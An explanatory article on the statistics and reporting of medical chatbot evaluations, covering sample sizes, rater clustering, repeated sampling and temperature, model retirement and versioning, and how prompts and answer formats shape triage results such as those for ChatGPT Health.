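Researchers can compare two models with fewer questions by giving both models the same ones. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so its effect partly cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. In symbols, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where A and B are the two models' scores. The covariance is larger when both models tend to do badly on the same questions.

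Suppose both models are right on 78% of questions and both wrong on 8%, while only the better model is right on 12% and only the weaker one on 2%. The scores are still 90% and 80%, but the team now needs only about 110 questions. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, giving both models the same questions would barely reduce the number needed. The team must also analyse the answers in pairs, for instance with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model got right.

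Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions, even with pairing. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a team needs about 970 questions to detect a gap of three percentage points between two models whose scores are moderately correlated. Many of the gaps that chatbot studies report are not much larger than three points.

In the Suzhou study, two of ChatGPT's 44 answers were unsafe, as were six of Doubao's 44. The Wilson intervals for these rates run from 1% to 15% for ChatGPT and from 6% to 27% for Doubao, so Doubao could be much less safe than ChatGPT or slightly safer.

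Some studies plan their sample sizes properly. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* based its calculation on McNemar's test, found that it needed 195 questions, and used 200 from a German medical exam. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* calculated that it needed 24 different patient profiles and used 30. It was right to count different profiles, though its sample is only large enough to detect a medium-sized difference.

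Other calculations count answers or scores. *A comparative analysis of large language models*, a study of advice on oral cancer, calculated that it needed "30 evaluations". It put 20 questions to three models, which gave 60 answers, so 10 questions would have met that target.

Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the same problem in *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*. Their sample size calculation called for 70 responses, and they collected 75 by putting 15 questions to five chatbots. They concede that these represent only 15 independent questions, and when they reanalysed the data to account for this, the overall difference between chatbots was still significant. Claude scored 0.6 points higher than Gemini on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.82. But none of the five subject areas, with three questions each,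 showed a significant difference. A small set of questions can therefore reveal a large gap, at least for questions like those in the set.

### Why 150 scores are not 150 observations

A chatbot's average score in one of these studies depends on which questions the team chose, which answers the chatbot happened to give, and which raters scored them. Adding raters makes the score for each answer more reliable, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would do on questions the team never asked.

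If five raters each score one answer to each of 30 questions, the study has 150 scores, but the five scores for an answer mostly repeat the same information. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing 150 by 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same answer. The result is 150 if the raters' scores are unrelated and 30 if they always agree. In the Suzhou study, the raters' kappa for safety was 0.84, and using that for r gives an effective sample size of about 34.

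So five careful raters add the equivalent of about four questions. Having several raters is still useful, because their agreement is evidence that the scores reflect the answers and not one person's taste. But treating each score as a separate test of the chatbot makes the confidence interval too narrow. For an accuracy of 80%, the interval would run from 73% to 86%, when the correct one runs from 63% to 91%.

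The same problem arises whenever observations share a question or a person, which statisticians call clustering. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, 36 health workers answered 15 questions twice, once with ChatGPT-3.5 and once without. That makes 1,080 responses, but a worker who knows little about a topic may do badly on several related questions, and all 36 may do badly on a confusing question. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their comparisons on the 44 questions rather than the 220 answers.

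Miller measured how much clustering can matter on a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 0.44 points. Accounting for the shared passages tripled it to 1.34 points.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The paper tests several paraphrases of each question and, because the paraphrases are not independent, resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty. But this kind of correction needs a reasonable number of clusters, which here are the questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction also produced unreliable intervals in small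 datasets. Better statistics can't make the estimate from a 15-question study precise.

### Asking the same question again

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, at random from candidates with different probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer. The Suzhou team could not measure this stochasticity, which can be large enough to change a ranking. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

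Suh, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient Transparency in Stochasticity Reporting in Large Language Model Studies*, examined how 159 studies in leading medical journals reported repeated questioning. Only 24 (15.1%) clearly reported how many times they had asked each question and, if more than once, what they did with the different answers. Another 134 did not give the number of attempts. One study stated that it had asked only once. Of the other 158, 20 (12.7%) analysed how consistent the repeated answers were. Ko and colleagues report the same percentages, but they took them from Suh and colleagues and did not make a separate count. Huo and colleagues reviewed an older sample of 137 studies, three of which repeated their prompts to check for consistency before submission.

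A team that asks each question several times also has to decide how to combine the answers into one score. The studies that explained their method made different choices, which can produce very different results. The last column below gives an invented example in which a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the team asks every question three times.

| How the team scored repeated answers | Studies (of 23) | Expected score in the example |
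|---|---|---|
| Used one attempt, such as the first | 17 | 60% |
| Averaged all attempts | 3 | 60% |
| Took the majority answer | 1 | 65% |
| Counted the question as correct if any attempt was | 2 | 94% |

Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds measures the best a model can do, which might interest a developer but is a poor guide to what a patient who asks once will get. Suh and colleagues also worry that researchers could use this variation to present only favourable results. Readers can't detect this if the paper doesn't state the number of attempts.

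How much repetition helps depends on the source of the variation in scores. If a team asks n questions K times each and averages the scores, the variance of the average is (Q + A/K)/n. Q is the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others, and A is the variance between answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces only the A/K term.

In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes A twice as large as Q. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. Thirty questions asked four times each therefore measure average accuracy as precisely as 60 questions asked once, but take twice as much grading. If the aim is a single accuracy score, new questions are usually the better use of clinicians' time.

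Repetition is more useful when comparing models. If two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question (pairing) removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty, and what remains comes largely from chance in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that chance in the answers was the larger source of the remaining variation in most of its comparisons. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers. Repetition takes little effort on such tests because computers score them, but it could be less worthwhile for medical answers that clinicians grade.

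Repeating each question many times does not make up for having very few questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. With 30 questions, the same formula gives about 34 points for one attempt and 19 for ten.

Repeating questions also shows whether a chatbot gets the same ones wrong each time or makes errors unpredictably, which adding new questions can't show. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could get the same fifth of the questions wrong every time, or it could have a one-in-five chance of getting any question wrong. A hospital could warn its patients about the topics the first chatbot gets wrong, but protecting them from the second chatbot's errors would be much harder.

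### What temperature zero does and does not fix

Researchers who use an API can often reduce the variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable next word every time. Suh and colleagues call such a model "essentially deterministic", which is roughly right, but a model on a company's servers can still give different answers because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which word it chooses when two are almost equally probable.

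Repeatable answers help researchers check each other's work, but they can misrepresent what users see. Suppose the public version of a model runs at a temperature above zero and answers some question safely 90% of the time and harmfully 10% of the time. A study that tests the model at temperature zero will probably get the safe answer in every run and record no harm. To measure how often the harmful answer appears, a team has to ask the question repeatedly at the setting people actually use.

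Temperature zero doesn't necessarily make the overall score more precise either. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, a 60% chance becomes a certain success and a 40% chance a certain failure. The variation within each question disappears, but the variation between questions triples, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. In another of his examples, temperature zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. Wang calls the method "brittle" because it works only for comparisons of exactly the same model.

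Many clinical teams can't set the temperature. Alshahrani and colleagues, for example, used the chatbots' ordinary web pages, which did not let them see or change it. They could have repeated their questions, but they asked each one once to keep the comparison uniform.

### When a small study is enough

A small study can be enough, because some conclusions need only one example. If a developer says that its chatbot always sends a child with seizures to urgent care, one saved answer that recommends waiting at home disproves the claim. The researchers need to keep the exact prompt and answer and show that the advice was wrong, but they don't need a power calculation. The 20 unsafe answers in the Suzhou study are useful whatever the true rate of unsafe answers, because developers can test their chatbots for the same faults.

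Small studies are also reasonably good at finding common failures. If a chatbot fails on 5% of questions, a random set of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one failure. That chance drops to 26% if the chatbot fails on 1% of questions, and to 3% if it fails on 0.1%. Finding no failures in a set of 30 is therefore some evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones.

One failure also doesn't show how often the chatbot makes the mistake, whether a rival chatbot makes it less often, or whether a doctor would have made it too. The mistake may even have been a fluke, which the team can easily check by asking the same question another 50 times. If the mistake appears in 20 of those answers, other researchers can expect to reproduce it, and the developer can check whether a fix works.

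A failure rate of 40% on one question applies only to that question. Researchers looking for failures choose questions they expect to produce them, so the share of bad answers depends on how well they choose. To estimate how often parents receive unsafe advice, researchers would need a large random sample of what parents actually type.

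## Which model was tested and how soon it is out of date

A study's results apply to the model it tested, and developers replace models quickly. The Suzhou team tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026, less than a month after its release. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifespans. OpenAI still offers GPT-5.5 through its API but has withdrawn many of the models that clinicians have tested.

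### Which models researchers choose

Almost all early studies tested ChatGPT. It was tested in 135 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, while 11 tested Google's Bard and eight tested Microsoft's Bing Chat. Only 16 teams explained why they chose their model. Eight of them were following up an earlier study, and most of the others mentioned where the model was available or whether it was open.

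The range of models named in papers has widened. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched papers for the names of model families, which are groups of releases such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Papers named five families in the first quarter of 2023 and 37 in the second quarter of 2026, while the most mentioned family's share of mentions fell from 72% to 25%. Models built for medicine never made up more than 2.6% of a quarter's mentions.

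Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted the specific models named in biomedical abstracts up to March 2026 and found that 66% of the mentions were of OpenAI models. OpenAI's decisions therefore affect whether other teams can repeat much of this research.

### What identifies the system that answered

"ChatGPT" is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. "GPT-4o" is more specific but still covers three dated releases, from May, August and November 2024. OpenAI calls these releases snapshots, and an identifier such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to only one of them.

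A shorter name is often an alias, a label that the company attaches to a particular snapshot. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, "gpt-4" stands for a snapshot from June 2023. Companies switch some aliases to newer models. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A team that used this name in April would have tested a different model from a team that used it in June.

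The model is also only part of the system that answers a patient. The company that runs a public chat page can add hidden instructions before the user's question, let the model search the web, and carry over details from earlier chats. A chatbot that searches the web may find a guideline published last week. If details from an earlier chat show that the user is a doctor, the answer may be more technical. Researchers who use an API write most of the instructions themselves and usually decide whether the model can search.

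A reader who knows the product and the date the questions were asked can sometimes work out which model answered, because companies announce many of their changes. But the Suzhou team recorded its dates and still couldn't tell which variant of DeepSeek V4 it had tested.

Researchers often don't report how they accessed the model, when they questioned it, or whether it could use information from the web. Ko and colleagues reviewed 159 studies in leading journals and found that 84 stated how the team had accessed the model. Of these, 55 used a public chat page, 29 used a public API, and 17 used a local model or an institution's own API, with some using more than one. Just over half of the 159 studies (81) gave the date of the questions, and only 10 mentioned whether the model could use information from the web.

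Few papers report settings either. *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, a conference poster by Hanauer, Chen and Zheng, reviewed 173 clinical papers. Of the 96 that used GPT-4, 13 reported settings such as temperature. Many of the other teams may not have known the temperature, because chat pages don't show it. API users may soon be unable to report it for some models too, since Google marked its temperature setting as deprecated in July 2026, a warning to developers to stop relying on it.

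### How often researchers report the version

Three reviews give very different figures for how many papers report the model version.

| Review | Papers that reported it | What counted | Where the reviewers looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 0.7% (1 of 137) | A full description of the version | Full text |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 67.8% of records that named a model | A version, an access date, a setting such as temperature, or an equivalent | Title and abstract |
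| Ko and colleagues | 96.9% (154 of 159) | Any mention of a version | Full text and supplements |

If Huo and colleagues had accepted "3.5" or "4" alone as the model version, 59 of their 135 ChatGPT studies (44%) would have passed. The remaining gap between that 44% and Ko and colleagues' 96.9% is probably due to the choice of papers. Ko and colleagues included only papers from journals in the top tenth of their specialty, and their search ran eight months longer, to June 2024.

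The poster by Hanauer and colleagues falls between the two. It found that 31 of 173 papers (18%) named the model only as "ChatGPT", which suggests that about 82% gave at least a basic version. But it also found that 72 papers (42%) gave neither a date nor a version number. These counts can both be right only if "version number" in the second means something more exact than "3.5" or "4".

Ko and colleagues argue that their high figure means readers can accurately trace the specific models. That seems too generous, since "GPT-4o" could refer to any of three models. Their figure does show that leading journals seldom print only "ChatGPT". The 0.7% is a better estimate of the share of papers that would let another team select exactly the same model, but it is probably too low for recent work.

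Reporting of model versions has improved. By the standard of Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 38.4% of the records from 2023 identified the version, compared with 73.5% of those from 2026. Some of this improvement may come from the models' names rather than from more careful researchers, because a name like "Gemini 2.5 Pro" includes the version and "ChatGPT" does not.

Randomised trials gave the model's version less often than any other type of empirical study. Only half of the 58 trials that named a model also gave a version or equivalent detail, compared with 83% of studies that compare several models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence cannot be attributed to a particular version. That conclusion is too strong, because they searched only titles and abstracts. A trial's abstract has to cover participants, treatment and outcomes in a few hundred words, so the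 version may well appear in the methods section instead. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the proportion giving a version runs from 38% to 62%.

### How old the models are at publication

Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated the evaluation lag from publication dates and a hand-made table of model releases. For each paper, they listed the families named in the title or abstract and looked up each family's latest release at the time of publication. They then counted the quarters between the newest of these releases and the paper. In symbols,

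lag = q − max r(f, q)

where q is the quarter of publication, r(f, q) is the quarter of family f's latest release by then, and the maximum is over all the families that the paper names.

They illustrate their method with a randomised trial that names GPT-4 and appeared in the second quarter of 2026. The latest GPT-4 release in their table is GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, so the trial's lag is four quarters. A paper published at the same time that names only ChatGPT has a lag of 13 quarters, because they count "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whose last release in the table is from the first quarter of 2023.

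The team could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. A straight line fitted to the quarterly averages rises by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the lag grew by about one month every three months.

Some of this growth is automatic, because papers about a model family with no new releases fall one quarter further behind every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if each family's share of the papers had stayed at its 2023 level and only the lag within each family had changed.

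In this scenario, the average lag rises by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reaches 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It rises by less than a full quarter each time because developers kept updating some of the families, including GPT-4. The share of the drift that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

with a 95% interval from 50% to 65%. On these figures, researchers do move to newer models, but too slowly to keep the lag from growing.

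### How the method affects the lag

Counting "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 makes sense for early papers. Hanauer and colleagues did so because GPT-3.5 was then the main free version. OpenAI also used the name "ChatGPT API" for GPT-3.5 Turbo until April 2024, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*. By 2026, the assumption is badly out of date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and both are much newer than GPT-3.5.

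The search pattern in the paper's supplement seems to add to the problem. It matches "GPT-4" only at the start of a word, so it misses "ChatGPT-4" and "ChatGPT-4o". It does match the "ChatGPT" in those names, which it counts as GPT-3.5. A test of a 2024 model therefore counts as a test of one from early 2023, unless "GPT-4" also appears separately in the abstract.

Papers that name only ChatGPT could inflate the average lag considerably. About 2,070 records name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, with a median lag of eight quarters. Suppose 25% of the papers from spring 2026 named only ChatGPT (an invented share). At 13 quarters each, they would account for 3.25 of the 6.08 quarters in the average. If those teams had actually used models that were three quarters old, the average would fall to about 3.6.

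The rule about the latest release has the opposite effect. The trial in the example gets a lag of four quarters because GPT-4.1 existed when the trial appeared. If its participants used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, the true lag is 13 quarters. As a check, Bin Tareaf and colleagues repeated the analysis with the earliest release of each family, and the trend doubled to 0.673 quarters of lag per quarter. That version overstates the lag for many papers, since it treats a study of Gemini 3 as a study of Google's Bard.

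The release table ends in 2025, so it lacks GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which were released in March and April 2026. A paper that tested either model therefore looks up to two quarters more out of date than it is. This is a smaller distortion, since few papers published by June 2026 could have tested them.

The lag still grows when the analysis includes only the 3,468 records that name a model family with a release in 2024 or later, which excludes papers that mention only ChatGPT. In these records, the lag grows by 0.237 quarters per quarter, or about three weeks every three months. The latest-release rule probably makes this figure too low. So the lag is likely growing, but the eighteen-month average and the 56% are much less certain.

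### Why randomised trials seem to test older models

The median randomised trial had a lag of seven quarters (21 months), compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for publication date, trials tested models 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. A second statistical method gave a difference of only 1.6 quarters, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

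Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials test older models because trial teams choose them, not because trials take a long time. They call a model family discontinued if it has had no release since the end of 2023. By that definition, 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among the 22 trials of current families, the lag differed from that of other studies by only 0.02 quarters, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.55.

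That comparison can't detect slow trials, because of the latest-release rule. If two papers appear in the same quarter and GPT-4 is the newest family in both, they get the same lag, even if one team collected its data a month before publication and the other two years before. Eleven of the 22 trials name GPT-4, so the method would have found little or no extra lag among them however long they took. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out a delay, but adding more trials wouldn't solve this problem.

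A slow trial can also look like one that used an old model from the start. Suppose a team began a trial with ChatGPT in mid-2023, when GPT-3.5 was the standard free version, and published it in 2025. The analysis would count it as a trial of a discontinued model family, although the model was current when the team chose it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know when participants in each trial used the model.

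The 62% figure (36 of 58 trials) is also fragile, because 29 of the abstracts gave no version. If all 29 wrote only "ChatGPT", the method would have counted every one of them as a trial of a discontinued family, leaving only seven trials that gave a version or similar detail and still counted as discontinued. The real number is probably higher than seven, but it can't be determined from the abstracts alone.

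Even the label "discontinued" is debatable for GPT-3.5. The release table lists nothing for this family after the first quarter of 2023, but OpenAI's own list includes a snapshot from January 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Adding it would make GPT-3.5 a current family under Bin Tareaf and colleagues' rule. They could argue that the snapshot was a minor update and not a new model. Still, one missing line in a hand-made table could overturn the result, and they describe the table as the part of their analysis most open to challenge.

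Trials probably test older models than preprints do, if only because trials take longer. There isn't good evidence yet that researchers' choices are the main reason. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend that trial teams use the newest model available when they register the trial, or make the model replaceable. That is sensible whether the delay comes from researchers' choices or from the length of trials.

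### How many tested models have disappeared

Other researchers can check results from an old model if it is still available, but outsiders usually can't once a company has retired a commercial model. Wolfrath and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 PubMed abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models, which were mentioned 8,931 times in 5,242 papers. Two people checked a sample of 50 papers and found the extraction 96% accurate.

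In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years of publication. Only 2.9% of mentions were of models already retired at publication. For models with a known retirement date, the time from publication to retirement was about a year and a half (the abstract gives a median of 538 days, and the results section gives a mean of 546).

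These averages are probably too optimistic for newer models because they depend heavily on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept available for more than three years. Papers appeared an average of 660 days before retirement for GPT-4 and 708 days for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average was 345 days for GPT-5 and 98 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic retired 16 months after its release. A third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement. Wolfrath and colleagues also excluded abstracts that gave only a name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so their figures describe the better-reported part of the literature.

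Many of the retirement dates in the study were still in the future when the team collected them. OpenAI's list, updated in November 2026, and endoflife.date show what has happened since.

| Model | Papers | Retirement date in the study | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | Closed on that date |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | Closed on that date |
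| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 | 23 October 2026 | Closed on that date |
| o1 | 96 | 23 October 2026 | Closed on that date |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | Still due to close on that date |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None announced | Due to close on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 October 2026 | Still open to earlier users in late October |

The October closures affected about 3,900 of the 8,931 mentions, or 44%. The 41.6% figure will also rise, because OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini only on 14 October. If nearly all the papers on these two models appeared after mid-January 2025, it would rise to close to 58%. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted the model names with one of the GPT-4o snapshots due to close in January, but they used it through Microsoft's Azure service, which may keep it available for longer.

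Google's dates have been less firm. In its cloud documentation, Google promised only that it would not retire Gemini 2.5 Pro before 16 October 2026. In September it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them and promised to keep them running until further notice. An independent tracker's page on *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives 1 December as the shutdown date. Under the September rule, the original team could repeat its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a team that had not used the models could not check the results independently.

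Retiring a model doesn't always end all access to it. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of its models, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. It also lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring a model. Researchers could use preserved weights to repeat an old study only if the company gave them access.

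Researchers get some warning before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, but it can withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June, a notice period of two months, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

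A drug trial from 2023 is still useful because the drug hasn't changed, but doctors can't use a study of GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict how GPT-6.2 will answer. Researchers could find out how far the old results still apply by asking the old model and its successor the same questions. The notice period before the old model is retired is their last chance to do this. OpenAI advises its business customers to make the same comparison before they switch.

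Published answers remain useful after a company retires a model, because other clinicians can score them again. Of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, 65 (47%) included all of the chatbot's responses. For the other studies, nobody outside the research team can check the scores, and nobody can question the same model again if the company has retired it.

### When the model changes but its name does not

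Wolfrath and colleagues assume that a model stays the same until it is retired. They note that this assumption may understate the problem, because companies can update a model or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. Outsiders cannot directly see such changes.

Researchers can miss even an announced change. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that wrote a program to question Gemini 3.7 Flash in September could run it again in November, see no error, and report Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers under the old name. OpenAI's API rejects requests for retired models, which is less convenient for businesses but safer for research.

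A company may update its chatbot while a research team is still collecting answers through the chat page. To check for this, the team can ask a few of the same questions at the start and end of data collection. A large change in the answers would suggest an update, although normal random variation could hide a small change.

### Archived models or the chatbots people use

Researchers can avoid model retirement and silent changes by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They can store the weights and run the model years later with the same settings. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend such models for work that must remain reproducible and want researchers to archive the weights alongside the paper. They cite studies in which open-weight models rivalled commercial ones at tasks such as summarising medical evidence and extracting findings from radiology reports.

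Open-weight models made up 12.2% of the mentions in their study, but probably not all of those results can be reproduced. DeepSeek-R1 was the most common, appearing in 193 papers. Anyone can download it, but people can also use DeepSeek's models on the company's website, where the company decides which version they get. Only a team that runs a saved copy can be sure of testing the same model again, and a name such as "Llama 3" doesn't identify the copy, because Meta released Llama 3 in several sizes.

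The argument for testing the public chat page is that patients use it. A parent who asks ChatGPT about vitamin D gets an answer that depends on OpenAI's hidden instructions and perhaps on a web search. A test of Llama on a hospital computer includes neither, so it can't show how safe that parent's answer is.

A study that uses the API is easier to repeat than one that uses the chat page, but it may test a model that the public can no longer use there. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but planned to keep it in the API until January 2027. For those eleven months, a team could test an exact snapshot of GPT-4o that ordinary ChatGPT users could no longer select.

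Which version of a model to test depends on the claim. A team that wants to know what advice parents receive should use the chat page, save every answer with its date, and accept that the result will soon be out of date. If the question is whether changing only the patient's sex changes a model's advice, it matters more that other researchers can repeat and vary the test. A saved open-weight model is best for that, followed by a dated API snapshot while it remains available.

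## How the questions are put: prompts, answer formats and conversations

Clinicians who ask the same model the same medical question can get different answers, depending on what else they type. A prompt may give the model a role, such as "experienced pediatrician", and include patient details, reference documents, sample answers, and instructions on the length or form of the reply. The model also receives earlier messages in the chat and any hidden instructions from the company. It processes all of this as one long text, so any part can affect the answer.

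### How the prompt changes the answer

In *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, which introduced the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, Park, Suh and colleagues (2024) warn that even a small change in wording can drastically change a model's output. Their example is asking a model to "determine" a LI-RADS category (a grade for liver findings on a scan) instead of to "calculate" it. They don't say how often this happens.

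*Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies. One compared prompts written in the style of a health professional with prompts written in the style of a patient. The professional style generally brought the advice closer to clinical guidelines, but the patient style did better for nutrition. The study had only 24 responses (four cases, two styles and three models), so the reversal could easily be chance. In another study, adding patient information leaflets to the prompt reduced critical medication errors more than the other methods tested.

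The required answer format can have a much larger effect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the case of an asthma patient who needed emergency care. Each model answered 25 times by choosing from four lettered options and 25 times in free text. In free text, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The two Claude models chose it every time.

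Some researchers also ask the model how confident it is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written cases and requested a confidence rating with each answer. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency. The ratings therefore gave almost no warning of mistakes.

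The model receives the earlier messages in a chat again with each new question. If a team asks 30 questions in one chat, a mistake in the third answer may therefore affect the fourth, and the order of the questions may affect the results. Starting a new chat for each question avoids this but leaves out the follow-up questions that are normal in a conversation.

Language may matter too, since developers train models on much more text in some languages than in others. Huo and colleagues found that only 10 of 137 studies stated the language, so readers often can't tell whether it contributed to a difference between two results.

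### What papers disclose about their prompts

Two of the reviews, by Huo and colleagues and by Ko and colleagues, checked how much researchers report about their prompts.

| Subject | Huo and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompts | 67.9% shared all prompts in full | 49.1% gave the exact wording |
| Chat sessions | 23.4% gave the number of prompts or chat windows | 34.0% said whether questions had separate chats or shared one |
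| Choice of wording | About 2% described testing their prompts | 15.7% gave reasons for the wording |

Fewer papers disclosed their prompts in the review by Ko and colleagues, even though it covered only leading journals, which might be expected to do better on all three. One likely reason is that the reviewers applied a stricter standard, the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, which requires the exact text, including punctuation and spaces. The kind of study probably matters too. In a study of chatbot health advice, the prompt is often just the patient's question, so a list of the questions discloses the full prompts. Other accuracy studies may add long instructions to an exam question or a scan report, and a team can easily print the question but only summarise the instructions.

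The other two rows differ mainly because the reviewers looked for different things. A team can state that it used a new chat for every question without counting the chats. It can also justify its prompt wording by citing a guideline without trying another one.

Huo and colleagues also found that 37 studies (27%) did not report where their prompts came from. More than half of the studies did not include the chatbot's full responses, so readers often can't tell whether a poor prompt caused a poor answer.

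The choice of prompts matters because researchers can raise a chatbot's score by improving the instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to think like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how urgently it needs care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90.0% of 60 cases, compared with 74% to 87% under four other prompts. This was a single run, so some of the gain may be chance. Few patients would type such an instruction, so the higher score is weak evidence about the advice they would get.

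### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice, which is advice on how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it judged them less urgent than they were.

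The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. For each of the 60 vignettes, the team created 16 variants by changing the patient's race and sex and by adding obstacles to care or a remark such as a friend's false reassurance. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency. The team entered each variant in a new chat and collected 960 answers.

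Every prompt used the same template, which appears in full in the study's supplement. The template told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and state its confidence. The chatbot had to choose even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

In 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency room. The two emergencies were an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The team also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 of those answers. Pooling all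 six emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are counted.

Before publication, one reviewer objected that the prompts did not resemble what patients write and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The team replied that fixed answer categories make results reproducible and reduce subjective interpretation. It kept the format, listed it as a limitation and did not test other prompts. After publication, OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

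Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially blamed the format for the failures. Their first study used 17 scenarios written largely by LLMs, including the asthma case above. Five models were right 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely, compared with 63.6% under the exam-style instructions. But the team had changed the background instructions and the answer format together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

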